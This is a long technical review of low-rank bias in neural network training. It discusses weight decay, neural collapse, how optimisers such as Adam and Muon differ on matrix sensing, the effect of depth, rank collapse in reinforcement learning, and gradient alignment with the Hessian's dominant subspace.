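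For ReLU networks with K layers, Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove that the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm, averaged over the layers, is at least

√λ · (training loss)^(−1/4 − 1/(2K)).

(They call the inverse of this ratio the stable rank, without the usual square.) If K = 10, λ = 0.01 and the training loss is 0.01, the average ratio is at least 0.40. The stable rank in the usual sense is then at most 6.3 if every layer has the same ratio. With a training loss of 1, this limit would be 100. In an experiment with two hidden layers of ten neurons, the average ratio rose with weight decay even when the network misclassified many examples, so low rank did not indicate a good fit.

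Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori apply these ideas to model merging, which means adding the weights of two networks trained on different tasks to get one network for both. For a linear model, t steps of training with weight decay give weights equal to (1 − ηλ)^t times the initial weights plus a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the two tasks' inputs are orthogonal, the weighted sum from one task has no effect on the other, and weight decay removes the initial weights. With their settings of η = 1, λ = 0.0001 and 100,000 steps, the initial weights shrink by a factor of about 22,000.

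Similar bounds hold for two-layer ReLU networks with a fixed output layer and for deep linear networks with balanced initial weights. If the inputs are only nearly orthogonal, with inner products of up to ε, the bound for two-layer networks has an extra error term of about ε/λ. With λ = 0.0001, this term is small only if ε is far below 0.0001.

In experiments with deeper ReLU networks and exactly orthogonal tasks, the merged network performed nearly as well as the separate ones, but only with enough weight decay. Merging failed when both networks had learned from the same inputs with different labels. The stable rank fell at about the time the merged network caught up with the separate ones, and Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori attribute this success to low rank. However, their proof for two-layer networks uses only the fact that the weights stay in the span of the training inputs, and that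 span may have many dimensions.

### Why neural collapse persists

Many well-trained deep classifiers show neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class shrink to one point and the points for the K classes end up equally far apart. These points span K − 1 dimensions around their common centre, whereas a strong bias of weight decay towards low rank should leave very few directions in the last layers. In deep neural collapse, several of the last layers have this structure.

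Theorists study neural collapse with the unconstrained features model, which treats the features that enter the last L layers as free parameters. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) showed that deep neural collapse is generally not optimal in this model with more than two layers and more than two classes, because weight decay favours solutions of even lower rank. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extended this result to the cross-entropy loss.

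The Schatten identity shows how collapse loses. Suppose that there are ten classes and that the last layers are linear. Under collapse, the matrix of average logits has nine equal singular values. In an alternative from Garrod and Keating, the classes form five pairs. The logits for a class are 1 for itself, −1 for its partner and 0 for the rest, which gives five singular values of 2. A third option places the classes evenly around a circle and needs only two singular values, but neighbouring classes are close together, so these must be about 26 to keep the same margin. Weight decay acts on the L layers and on the features, so the exponent is 2/(L + 1). For a margin of 1, the sums are:

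| Layers after the features | Collapse (rank 9) | Pairs (rank 5) | Circle (rank 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 52.4 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.9 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 9 | 6.3 | 5.9 |

Collapse has the smallest weight-decay penalty of the three only with a single layer. At equal margins, the pairs also have a lower cross-entropy loss than collapse because each class is further from its partner. Garrod and Keating prove that with linear layers, collapse is never the global minimum for L = 2 with at least six classes, or for L ≥ 3 with at least four. They prove a similar result for ReLU layers, which requires more classes and layers and one technical assumption.

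They attribute the fact that training still reaches collapse to the shape of the loss surface. When weight decay is weak, some collapsed solutions are stationary points with no direction of negative curvature, so gradient descent does not easily leave them. Weak decay also makes the difference in loss between collapse and competing solutions very small. Many different sets of weights produce the same logits, and in wide networks the space of weights that produce collapse has more dimensions than the space for any solution of lower rank. In the example with ten classes, the ratio of its dimension to that of the space for the pairs approaches 9/5 as width grows.

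In simulations with ten classes and two linear layers, Garrod and Keating found that collapse was more frequent in wider networks and with weaker weight decay, as this account predicts. But training runs do not necessarily end more often in a set with more dimensions, and they describe this part of the argument as heuristic. The argument also leaves out the initial weights and the optimiser, which they expect to matter when decay is very weak.

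Low-rank solutions also appear in real networks. Garrod and Keating attached three linear layers to a residual network and penalised the features and the last layers, as in the model. The trained networks had four singular values above 0.000001 on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, whereas neural collapse would give nine. With ordinary weight decay of 0.01 on all parameters, the CIFAR-10 network again had low rank and did not show neural collapse.

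### Whether to call this bias implicit

Galanti and colleagues call their low-rank effect implicit, although it needs an explicit penalty. Under the stricter definition used so far, the effect is not implicit because it needs that penalty. The stricter definition is more useful for finding out what caused a measured low rank.

The wider usage of "implicit bias", which Jacot adopts, refers to the preference among functions that follows from a penalty on parameters. This usage is also reasonable, because weight decay only penalises large parameters, and the architecture determines which functions that favours. In a linear network, the same penalty favours a small Frobenius norm with one layer, a small nuclear norm with two, and something closer to low rank with more.

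The difference between training with and without weight decay is less clear in classification, because training with the cross-entropy loss tends towards a large margin relative to the parameter norm even without decay. Jacot trained classifiers on four classes in the plane, with and without weight decay, and the decay made little difference to the class boundaries. Depth had a visible effect, as three classes met at some points in two-layer networks but at none in nine-layer networks. A bottleneck rank of 1 implies that there are no such points, because a point on a line can border at most two classes.

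The one-way jumps described by Wang and Jacot depend on weight decay, but in one respect they are implicit even under the strict definition. SGD can move to a lower-rank solution even when a higher-rank one has a lower penalised loss, so minimising that loss does not fully explain the jumps.

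## Controlled experiments on optimiser, depth and test error

The theorems so far concern gradient descent, gradient flow or SGD, but developers of large models mostly use other optimisers, such as Adam and Muon. Researchers can test whether low rank depends on the optimiser by changing the update rule while keeping the data, model and starting weights fixed. Other experiments vary the network's depth or limit the rank directly. Experiments that also measure test error help show whether low rank is useful.

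### A symmetry that Adam breaks

Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Muon keeps a running average of the gradient matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1 before each step. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) uses a symmetry of matrix factorisation to compare such optimisers.

Suppose a model learns the matrix W = UVᵀ. Multiplying both factors on the right by a rotation matrix Q, for which QQᵀ = I, leaves the model and its loss unchanged, because UQ(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ. The gradients of both factors rotate in the same way. If G is the gradient of U and η is the step size, a gradient descent step from the rotated start gives UQ − ηGQ = (U − ηG)Q. The rotated run therefore has the same W as the original run at every step. Muon also has this property, because the rotation changes only the gradient's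 singular vectors and Muon changes only its singular values.

Adam lacks this property because it squares the gradient entry by entry, and the result depends on the choice of coordinates. For example, suppose U and V are each the single row (1, 0), and the loss is ½w², where w = UVᵀ starts at 1. Both gradients are (1, 0). Adam's first step moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by the full step size, whatever the gradient's size. With a step size of 0.1, both factors become (0.9, 0) and w falls to 0.81. Rotating the start by 45 degrees makes both factors and both gradients (0.71, 0.71). Adam then moves both entries of each factor by 0.1, and w falls to 0.74. Gradient descent with the same step size reaches 0.81 from both starts.

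Singh proves that an update rule that uses only the current gradient G respects the rotational symmetry exactly when it has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is any matrix-valued function. Rotations leave GGᵀ unchanged, so such a rule does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Adam is unaffected only by reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs.

### Nine optimisers and one hidden matrix

Singh tested nine optimisers on matrix sensing, using 462 random measurements of a hidden 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3. There were twice as many measurements as free parameters in such a matrix, but far fewer than its 1,600 entries. Both factors were full-size, their entries started at a scale of 0.001, and there was no weight decay. Every optimiser fitted the measurements almost exactly within 20,000 steps.

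One of the nine, scalar-Adam, is a control that restores the symmetry by replacing Adam's separate denominators with a single one for all weights. Each error below is the distance from the hidden matrix divided by that matrix's norm, averaged over three runs. An all-zero matrix would have an error of 1.

| Optimiser | Respects the symmetry | Error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
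| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 | 12.80 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 | 14.37 |

The two groups did not overlap in any run. Singh chose the learning rates that gave the lowest errors on these same problems, which biases every optimiser's reported error downwards. The choice hardly matters for Adam, whose error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five learning rates spanning a factor of 100. Muon is much more sensitive, and its error was 0.915 at its lowest learning rate.

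Muon also did better than a nuclear-norm minimiser, which had an average error of 0.034. In one of the three problems, Muon found the hidden matrix even though another matrix that fitted the measurements had a slightly smaller nuclear norm (38.416 against 38.509). Muon's bias is therefore not simply towards a small nuclear norm.

### From separate step sizes to a shared one

Singh then interpolated between Adam and scalar-Adam by dividing by dᵖ·s¹⁻ᵖ, where d is a weight's own denominator, s is the shared one, and p is between 0 and 1. As p went from 1 (Adam) to 0 (scalar-Adam), the error fell from 0.570 to 0.459, 0.348, 0.260 and 0.201, and the effective rank fell from 14.5 to 5.4. The error also fell steadily at four of five fixed learning rates, but not at the highest.

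Lowering p restores the symmetry and makes the step sizes equal. To separate these effects, Singh tried a version with one denominator for each row of a factor, which preserves the symmetry but keeps the step sizes unequal. This version had an error of 0.461 and an effective rank of 9.0. Restoring the symmetry alone closed about 60% of the gap in effective rank between Adam and scalar-Adam, but only about 30% of the gap in error.

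The rest of the gap is consistent with the earlier account of sequential learning, in which large singular values grow faster than small ones under gradient descent. Adam weakens this effect by taking relatively large steps on weights with small gradients.

Adam's errors are not due to an unlucky choice of coordinates. On each of 12 problems, Singh applied four random rotations to Adam's starting point. The rotations changed the learned matrix by about a third of its norm, but the average error fell only from 0.544 to 0.537. When the initial weights are random, no rotation is better on average than any other.

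### Signum, Shampoo and the limits of the symmetry

Respecting the symmetry does not guarantee a low error. On larger problems, from 64 × 64 to 256 × 256, Shampoo did worse than Adam at four of five sizes, although Singh did not tune its damping setting. Another rule that respects the symmetry, which rescales each factor's gradient using the other factor, also did worse than Adam on the 40 × 40 problem, with an error of 0.61.

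The symmetry is not necessary either. Signum, which uses only the sign of each entry in a running average of the gradient, breaks it. But when Singh lowered the learning rate over 40,000 steps instead of 20,000, signum's error fell from 0.445 to 0.054, and over 60,000 steps to almost zero. This worked only with a high initial learning rate. The other seven optimisers stayed in the same groups at every size.

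How fast an optimiser grows small singular values compared with large ones also matters. The earlier target has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and both entries start at 10⁻⁶. Under an idealised Muon without momentum, the square root of each entry grows at the same constant rate until the entry reaches its target. If that rate is 1, the entry with target 1 gets there at a time of about 1 and the entry with target 4 at about 2. Under gradient flow, the entry with target 4 finishes first and the entry with target 1 much later.

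Muon's success therefore needs an explanation other than sequential learning. Muon is also less sensitive to the starting scale. When Singh raised this scale from 0.001 to 0.01, gradient descent's error rose from 0.131 to 0.318, while Muon's stayed at 0.000. Singh does not prove a theorem linking these growth rates to the rank of the final solution, and leaves that to future work.

### Targets that are only roughly low-rank

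Singh next added a weak component with many directions to the rank-3 matrix. The table gives this component's share of the squared Frobenius norm and the average errors over ten runs.

| Share outside the top three directions | Gradient descent | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.112 | 0.542 | 0.000 |
| 1% | 0.214 | 0.555 | 0.191 |
| 4% | 0.351 | 0.597 | 0.354 |
| 12% | 0.549 | 0.685 | 0.580 |
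| 25% | 0.727 | 0.776 | 0.752 |

All the errors rise because there are too few measurements to determine the added component. Muon loses its advantage over gradient descent at about 4%, which is consistent with how quickly it grows small singular values.

The ranking is less clear on real data. Singh used four hyperspectral images, which record the brightness of each pixel at many wavelengths. Each image becomes a matrix with one row per pixel and one column per wavelength, and the task is to fill in missing entries. When Singh chose learning rates by training loss, gradient descent was far more accurate than Adam on the first two images tested. On one of them, Indian Pines, its error was 0.0151, compared with 0.0263 for Adam. But most of this advantage disappeared when Singh extended Adam's range of learning rates and chose each optimiser's rate by its error on the missing entries.

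Singh compared the optimisers on all four images, each with two amounts of data, using learning rates chosen in this second way. Adam was clearly better in three of the eight settings and gradient descent in none. The largest difference was 11%, on the Salinas image. Adam's solutions for Salinas had a higher effective rank than those of gradient descent at the smallest learning rate in this comparison, so the more accurate optimiser there had the weaker low-rank bias.

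At that learning rate, Adam's matrices still differed from those of gradient descent by between 5% and 18%, while scalar-Adam's differed by no more than 0.06%. Adam does not always find the higher-rank solution. On the image called Botswana, its solution had a lower effective rank than that of gradient descent.

### Attention heads and LoRA

The same symmetry exists in transformers. An attention head's scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product, so rotating both together leaves the scores unchanged. Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47, starting each pair from rotated copies of the same weights. With Adam, the two copies differed after the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. With SGD and scalar-Adam, they differed only by rounding errors. With Muon, the copies also drifted apart, but no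 further than they did after a tiny random change to the weights.

Singh measured the effective rank of the change in these products during training. At equal training loss, it was 12.3 for SGD, 14.2 for scalar-Adam, 14.3 for Muon and 17.3 for Adam. Accuracy on unseen sums was about 40% for all four, with no visible gain from lower rank.

In LoRA, rotating the two thin matrices in opposite ways leaves their product unchanged. Under Adam, Singh's rotated LoRA runs on text produced updates that differed by 28%, but their losses on new text differed by less than 0.001 nats, so quite different updates can predict almost equally well.

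### What carries over from gradient descent

Some theorems about gradient flow extend to other optimisers. Singh shows that an optimiser that divides the whole gradient by a single positive number, which may change over time, follows the same path as gradient flow in the limit of small steps, but at a different speed. It also reaches the same endpoint, unless it slows down so much that it never completes the path. Results about the order in which singular values grow therefore apply to these optimisers too, but results about how long the growth takes do not.

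Adam does not divide all gradient entries by the same number. It also breaks the conservation law that keeps neighbouring factors balanced, which several proofs for linear networks rely on. In the 40 × 40 experiment, the imbalance UᵀU − VᵀV had an average norm of 5.37 after training with Adam, 1.65 with Muon and 0.06 with gradient descent. Muon nevertheless recovered the hidden matrix almost perfectly. When a proof does not apply, the optimiser may still find a low-rank solution, but for a different reason.

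Singh's experiments leave out weight decay, which would add an explicit pull towards low rank. Many large models use AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Singh cites work by Xie and Li (2024) that characterises AdamW by a limit on the largest absolute weight, so the earlier calculations, which turn a squared-norm penalty into a Schatten quasi-norm, do not directly apply to it.

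Singh also summarises other recent work on Muon. Kang and colleagues (2026) prove that Muon grows all singular values at the same rate in LoRA-style factorisations. Fan and colleagues (2025) and Gronich and Vardi (2026) find that, in classification, Muon favours a large margin relative to the spectral norm (the largest singular value). This bias does not by itself imply low rank, because diag(1, 0) and diag(1, 1) have the same spectral norm but ranks 1 and 2. Dragutinović and colleagues (2026) show that Muon can lack gradient descent's tendency to learn simple structure first, which makes it more prone to fitting spurious features on some data.

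The proofs for gradient descent therefore identify a mechanism that can produce low rank, but they do not predict the rank of a language model trained with AdamW or Muon, so that rank has to be measured.

### Depth as a cause

An earlier line of experiments attributed low rank to depth instead of the optimiser. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, proposed the conjecture mentioned earlier, that low-rank embeddings become more common among a network's possible parameter settings as depth grows. Training would then be more likely to end at one. (Their effective rank is the entropy itself, without the exponential.)

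To test this before training, they drew 4,096 sets of random weights for networks with 1 to 16 layers of width 32. Deeper networks tended to have lower effective rank, whether linear or ReLU. They then trained networks to zero training error on a regression task. Training moved the effective rank towards the rank of the task, but deeper networks still ended with a lower effective rank. Networks with four or eight layers had the lowest test error, even though deeper ones had lower effective rank.

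The pattern also appeared with Adam, with a second-order method, with an evolutionary algorithm and even with random search, which uses no gradients. Huh and colleagues show that depth lowers the rank under many optimisers. This is compatible with Singh's finding that the optimiser changes the rank, because Singh compares optimisers at a fixed depth of two factors.

Depth can also prevent a good fit. When Huh and colleagues trained deep ReLU networks on linear functions, the training loss rose with both the depth and the rank of the function, while shallow networks fitted the same functions perfectly. They suggest that a bias towards low rank is the reason, but acknowledge that poor optimisation could also be the cause.

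Jacot's later theory of bottleneck rank gave a reason why deep networks would favour low rank under weight decay. *InRank* (2023) studied the total weight updates of two types of recurrent network, GRUs and LSTMs. With other settings fixed, the updates became clearly low-rank when the GRU went from two layers to four and the LSTM from two to six.

### Adding linear layers to image classifiers

Huh and colleagues also used depth to change the bias without changing what a network can represent. They replaced each layer's weight matrix W with a product such as W₂W₁, with no nonlinear function between the factors. After training, multiplying the factors gives an ordinary network of the original size. The code for *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* can make this replacement in an existing classifier, such as AlexNet.

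*The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* reports that adding linear layers improved test accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet. The extra layers don't change the set of functions the network can represent, so the improvement must come from training. Lower rank may not be the cause, because the extra factors also change how fast the network learns each direction and, if training uses weight decay, the penalty on their product W. An experiment would have to hold these other changes fixed to isolate the effect of rank.

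### Rank loss in reinforcement learning

*Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which falling rank accompanies worse performance. In deep Q-learning, a network learns to predict the total future reward of each possible action. The correct totals are usually unknown, so the network is trained by bootstrapping, in which the target is the reward just received plus the network's own earlier prediction of future reward.

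Kumar and colleagues measured the rank of the features in a network's second-to-last layer by counting how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach 99% of the sum of all of them. When they trained networks on fixed recordings of Atari games, this count fell to between 20 and 100, although the layer had 512 features. Game scores generally fell with it. Taking more gradient steps on the same data made both problems worse, and using four times as much data did not prevent them.

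They then tested possible causes one by one. The rank still fell when they restarted the network from new random weights before each round of fitting, and when the network only had to evaluate a fixed strategy. It did not fall when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with the total rewards observed, so bootstrapping was necessary for the rank to fall.

Their simplified model shows how repeated fitting widens the gaps between singular values. Suppose each round multiplies the previous round's result by 0.98 in one direction and 0.8 in another, then adds 1 to both. Both values are 1 after the first round, but over many rounds they approach 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50 and 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5, so one becomes ten times as large as the other.

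The loss of rank leaves the network with too few features to fit new targets. In a small grid world where Kumar and colleagues could calculate the correct values, a linear function of the features fitted these values less well as the rank fell. They also improved results on the fixed Atari recordings by adding a penalty on the singular values to prevent the collapse. This is evidence that the rank affects performance, although the penalty may also have changed training in other ways.

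### Networks that start collapsed

Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, tracked the rank of activations throughout training in 4,084 networks, each trained to learn a linear function from 32 examples. They recorded the lowest stable rank in any layer and sorted the runs into four groups.

| Course of the stable rank | Share of runs | Runs with training loss below 0.001 |
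|---|---|---|
| Always above 1.5 | 43% | 35% |
| Fell to 1.5 or below, then recovered | 5% | 83% |
| Stayed low, with effective rank above 1.5 | 26% | 41% |
| Collapsed to about rank 1 | 27% | 1% |

The collapsed runs almost always failed, but training did not cause their collapse. In a related set of 6,804 runs, all 2,846 collapsed networks already had a stable rank of at most 1.05 after the first gradient step. Half of the 6,804 runs started from rank-1 weights, but 29% of those with ordinary initial weights also collapsed. Deeper networks collapsed more often. Residual connections reduced the collapse rate from 44% to 9%.

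The rank of the target function made no detectable difference to the lowest rank in the network. This kind of low rank therefore comes from passing signals through many layers, not from simple structure in the task. Activations for different inputs can become nearly parallel across those layers even before training.

A single measure of rank can mislead, as experiments with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 showed. Of 192 plain convolutional networks, 41 collapsed, and all 41 performed at chance level. Another 18 failed despite a high stable rank, because their gradients had vanished and they never trained. One network reached 90% test accuracy with a stable rank of 1.05. A single direction dominated its activations, but its effective rank was at least 10.

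### Does lowering the rank improve test error?

Comparisons between finished networks cannot settle this question. In Gowda and Mittal's data, runs that stayed at low rank without collapsing reached a low training loss more often than runs that stayed at high rank (41% against 35%). Adjusting for architecture, optimiser, activation function, depth and the rank of the task reversed this result, and the low-rank runs' odds of reaching a low loss were then less than a third of the high-rank runs' odds. Galanti and colleagues found that lower rank accompanied higher test accuracy, but considered the effect of rank itself marginal.

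Even in Singh's sensing problem, where the hidden matrix has low rank by construction, a lower rank does not always mean a lower error. Signum's solutions had a lower effective rank than Lion's but a slightly higher error. A low-rank solution can still be inaccurate if its directions differ from those of the hidden matrix.

Singh also tested the effect of rank almost directly by raising the maximum rank of the factorisation for Indian Pines from 48 to 96. With gradient descent, the effective rank rose from 13.6 to 20.3 and the error rose by about 4%. With Adam, the effective rank rose from 27.7 to 58.3 and, judging from the reported gap between the two optimisers, the error rose by more than a third. With Muon, however, the error fell by about 9% even though the effective rank rose from 36 to 45.

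The evidence on spurious correlations is mixed too. Dragutinović and colleagues link them to the loss of a simplicity bias, but *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that learning more diverse features overcame them in simple settings. In language modelling, ensembles trained for diversity did no better than ordinary random ones.

The match between task and model explains these results better than a general benefit of low rank does. If the useful structure in the data has few directions, a bias towards low rank can remove noise and reduce test error. If the task needs more directions, as in Q-learning with its changing targets, the same bias removes information that the network needs. This may also be why networks of intermediate depth performed best in Huh and colleagues' experiments, with shallower networks keeping too many directions for the task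 and deeper ones too few.

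## Measurements of weights, updates and training paths

The proofs and experiments so far mostly concern small or specially designed problems. In ordinary training runs, researchers find low rank in some cases but not others, depending on whether they measure the weights, the change in the weights since initialisation, the activations or the path of the parameters.

### Weight updates near the output

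The update W − W₀ leaves out the random initial weights, which would otherwise hide a low-rank change. Balzano and colleagues plot the update's singular values during training for a deep linear network and a multilayer perceptron (a fully connected nonlinear network) trained on MNIST, and for the convolutional network VGG and the vision transformer ViT-B trained on CIFAR-10. In all four networks, a small share of the singular values changed substantially, while the rest stayed small.

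The pattern from the linear proofs therefore also appears in common nonlinear networks. But the plots cover only one matrix per network, and taking it from the second-to-last layer favours low rank. Balzano and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that layers closer to the output have more low-rank structure. Both datasets also have ten classes, so the error signal starts from only ten numbers per example.

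### Weights in four kinds of network

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) measured weights during training in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*. They trained VGG-16 to classify images, a UNet to generate images, an LSTM to recognise speech and a transformer to model language, mostly with settings from earlier work. The largest singular values of the weight matrices grew disproportionately, and the effective rank of nearly every matrix fell.

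Their effective rank omits the exponential and divides the entropy by the matrix's rank. If 1,000 equal singular values become 500 equal ones, the entropy falls only from 6.9 to 6.2, although the effective rank as defined earlier halves. Dividing by the rank also makes layers of different sizes hard to compare. A matrix whose singular values are all equal has an effective rank of 0.046 at size 100 but 0.007 at size 1,000. The downward trend within each matrix is therefore more informative than the differences between layers.

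Yunis and colleagues also removed half of the singular values from every matrix except the last. The network performed nearly as well as the full one when they kept the larger half, and much worse when they kept the smaller half. This is a mild form of low rank, because storing half the singular directions of a square matrix takes as many numbers as storing the matrix itself.

The mechanism may differ from the one in the proofs for linear networks. Many of those proofs assume balanced initial weights, so that the singular vectors of neighbouring layers match. In these four networks, the singular vectors did not match at the start and aligned only weakly during training.

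Stronger weight decay lowered the rank in all four networks, and too much of it drove the weights to zero. Three of the networks used AdamW, so the effect is not limited to SGD.

The clearest link between rank and test performance came from grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. When they trained it on 30% of the possible sums with strong weight decay, the validation loss dropped suddenly, just as the weights became low-rank. Without weight decay, neither change happened during the run.

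When trained on 90% of the sums without weight decay, the network again generalised and its effective rank fell. Its weights had a much larger norm than those of the network trained with decay, so a small norm was not necessary for generalisation. Yunis and colleagues caution that high-rank solutions might generalise too.

### True labels and random labels

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues at the start of this report did not show what distinguishes a network that learns from one that memorises. Yunis and colleagues trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels and reached zero training error in both cases. The middle layers had low rank when the labels were true and much higher rank when they were random.

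The architecture and optimiser were the same in both cases, so the labels caused the difference. Gradient descent therefore does not produce equally low rank on all datasets it can fit.

The comparison does not show that low rank causes good generalisation. Random labels contain nothing that could generalise to new images, and fitting them may require more directions.

Yunis and colleagues found a link between low rank and pruning in VGG-16. They kept only the weights that were largest at the end of training, reset them to their values at epoch 4 of 164, and trained again. The pruned network developed leading singular vectors similar to those of the full network. A network that kept the same number of randomly chosen weights per layer did not, and it also trained worse.

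### Features and weights in transformers

In transformers, activations are often closer to low rank than weights are. In *Compressing Transformers*, Yu and Wu (2023) passed the ImageNet validation images through DeiT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks. For two of the linear layers in each block, they counted how many directions hold 90% of the energy in the inputs, outputs and weights. The outputs needed a smaller share of the available directions than the inputs or the weights did, and the weights were nearly full-rank.

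A layer's outputs can be more concentrated than both its weights and its inputs. Suppose a layer scales two directions by 3 and 1, and its inputs have standard deviations of 3 and 1 along them. The first direction holds 90% of the energy in the weights and 90% in the inputs. The outputs have standard deviations of 9 and 1, so the first direction holds 98.8% of their energy. This happens only when the layer amplifies the directions in which its inputs vary most.

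Yu and Wu used this difference to compress the model. They replaced layers with pairs of thinner ones that reproduce the main directions of the outputs rather than those of the weights. With 2,000 unlabelled images, they removed a third of DeiT-B's parameters and lost 0.23% in accuracy. They also applied the method to a language model.

Yu, Maddix and colleagues found in *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* that the singular values of time-series embeddings fall off sharply, unlike those of text or image embeddings. They attribute this to small input patches and smooth mappings, which concentrate the data in a few dimensions.

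Small singular values may still be useful. Singular values that depart from the pattern expected of a random matrix suggest that a layer has learned features. Earlier work using this comparison associated large outliers with well-trained matrices. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) uses random-matrix theory to argue that the small singular values of transformers matter too.

In some large language models, low rank is a design choice. Balzano and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, whose developers built a low-rank factorisation into its query matrices. LoRA also imposes low rank on the update, so its success shows that a low-rank update can be good enough, but not that unrestricted fine-tuning would produce one.

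### The gradient and a tiny subspace

The measurements so far are of individual matrices. Other researchers study the gradient of the whole network as a single vector with one entry per parameter. They compare it with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss along different directions.

In a classifier with k classes, the Hessian typically has about k large eigenvalues and many small ones. The k high-curvature directions span the dominant subspace, and the remaining directions form the bulk.

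In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) measured the share of the squared gradient that lies in the dominant subspace. They used a fully connected network on MNIST, and a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In each case the share started small and soon rose close to 1. The MNIST network has about 90,000 parameters, so almost all of its gradient lay in 10 of 90,000 dimensions. The dominant subspace changed little after about the first 100 steps, while the subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors kept changing.

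Gur-Ari and colleagues suggested that gradient descent may therefore happen mostly in this subspace. For a small step size η, a gradient descent step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient. If ten directions contain almost all of ‖g‖², moving in those ten alone should lower the loss almost as much. But this estimate ignores curvature, which is highest in exactly these directions.

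For a wider range of settings, they used an indicator that takes less computation, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the Hessian times the gradient. This cosine is large when the gradient lies in the dominant subspace. Its average ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 across the nine settings they list, including 0.89 with Adam and 0.86 with random labels. The random-label result shows that the alignment does not require the network to learn anything that generalises.

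The evidence on batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of each batch, is mixed. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* reports that the concentration of the gradient almost disappeared in a network with batch normalisation. But one of the networks Gur-Ari and colleagues tested also used batch normalisation, and its average cosine was 0.93.

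### Removing part of each update

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested the suggestion directly. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a transformer on small datasets with SGD until the gradient aligned with the dominant subspace. They then continued training from the same point with either only the dominant part of each update or only the bulk part, recomputing the subspace at every step.

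The loss stopped falling when each update kept only its dominant part, but fell as effectively as under ordinary SGD when each update kept only its bulk part, even though this removed most of the update's length. Both networks still had much room to improve at the time of the switch, with training accuracy at about 53% for the convolutional network and 69% for the transformer.

Mini-batch noise was the main cause of the alignment. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent with a small learning rate, the alignment quickly disappeared, and it returned when they switched back. Full-batch gradient descent can also align with the dominant subspace when the learning rate is large enough to bring training to the edge of instability. In this case too, the part of the update in the dominant subspace did not lower the loss further on its own.

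### Why the gradient points where little learning happens

Song and colleagues illustrate the effect with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). Its surface is a valley with steep sides along x and a floor that slopes gently along y. The losses on the two mini-batches differ from the full loss by +100xy and −100xy.

Suppose x = 0.02 and y = 1. The full gradient is (1000x, y) = (20, 1), so 99.8% of its squared length lies along x. But x contributes 0.2 to the loss, while y contributes 0.5.

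With a step size of 0.0001, a step along x alone ends at x = 0.008 or x = 0.028, depending on the mini-batch, and the average contribution of x to the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.212. A step along y alone lowers the loss by about 0.0001. These small decreases add up over thousands of steps, while the steps along x mostly replace one random displacement with another.

Full-batch gradient descent has no such noise. It multiplies x by 0.9 at each step, so after 100 steps x is almost zero and the gradient points along y. The two methods follow similar paths along the valley floor, but SGD's small displacements up the sides give it a very different gradient.

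Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, analyse how the step size produces this effect for quadratic losses in many dimensions. The basic calculation needs only one direction. If its curvature is λ, the gradient along it is g and the variance of the noise in that gradient is s², a step lowers the expected loss only if the step size is below

(2/λ) · g² / (g² + s²).

In the example, the gradient along x is 20 and the noise has a standard deviation of 100, so the limit is about 0.000077. Along y, the gradient is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so the limit is 0.4. Any step size between these limits raises the expected loss when SGD moves only along x, and lowers it when SGD moves only along y. Deng and colleagues prove that such a range exists at nearly every level of alignment if the dominant directions have much higher curvature than the bulk.

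They also derive a critical step size for the alignment itself. Steps below this size reduce the expected alignment and steps above it increase it, unless the alignment is already extremely high, in which case it falls at any step size. With a constant step size and a start far from the minimum, the alignment first falls as SGD descends the steep sides of the valley. It then rises and settles at a high level that depends on the noise and the curvature.

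The theory assumes that the dominant subspace takes up a fixed share of all dimensions as their number grows. In the MNIST network of Gur-Ari and colleagues, this subspace has only 10 of about 90,000 dimensions. A quadratic loss also has the same curvature everywhere, whereas the curvature of a real network's loss changes during training.

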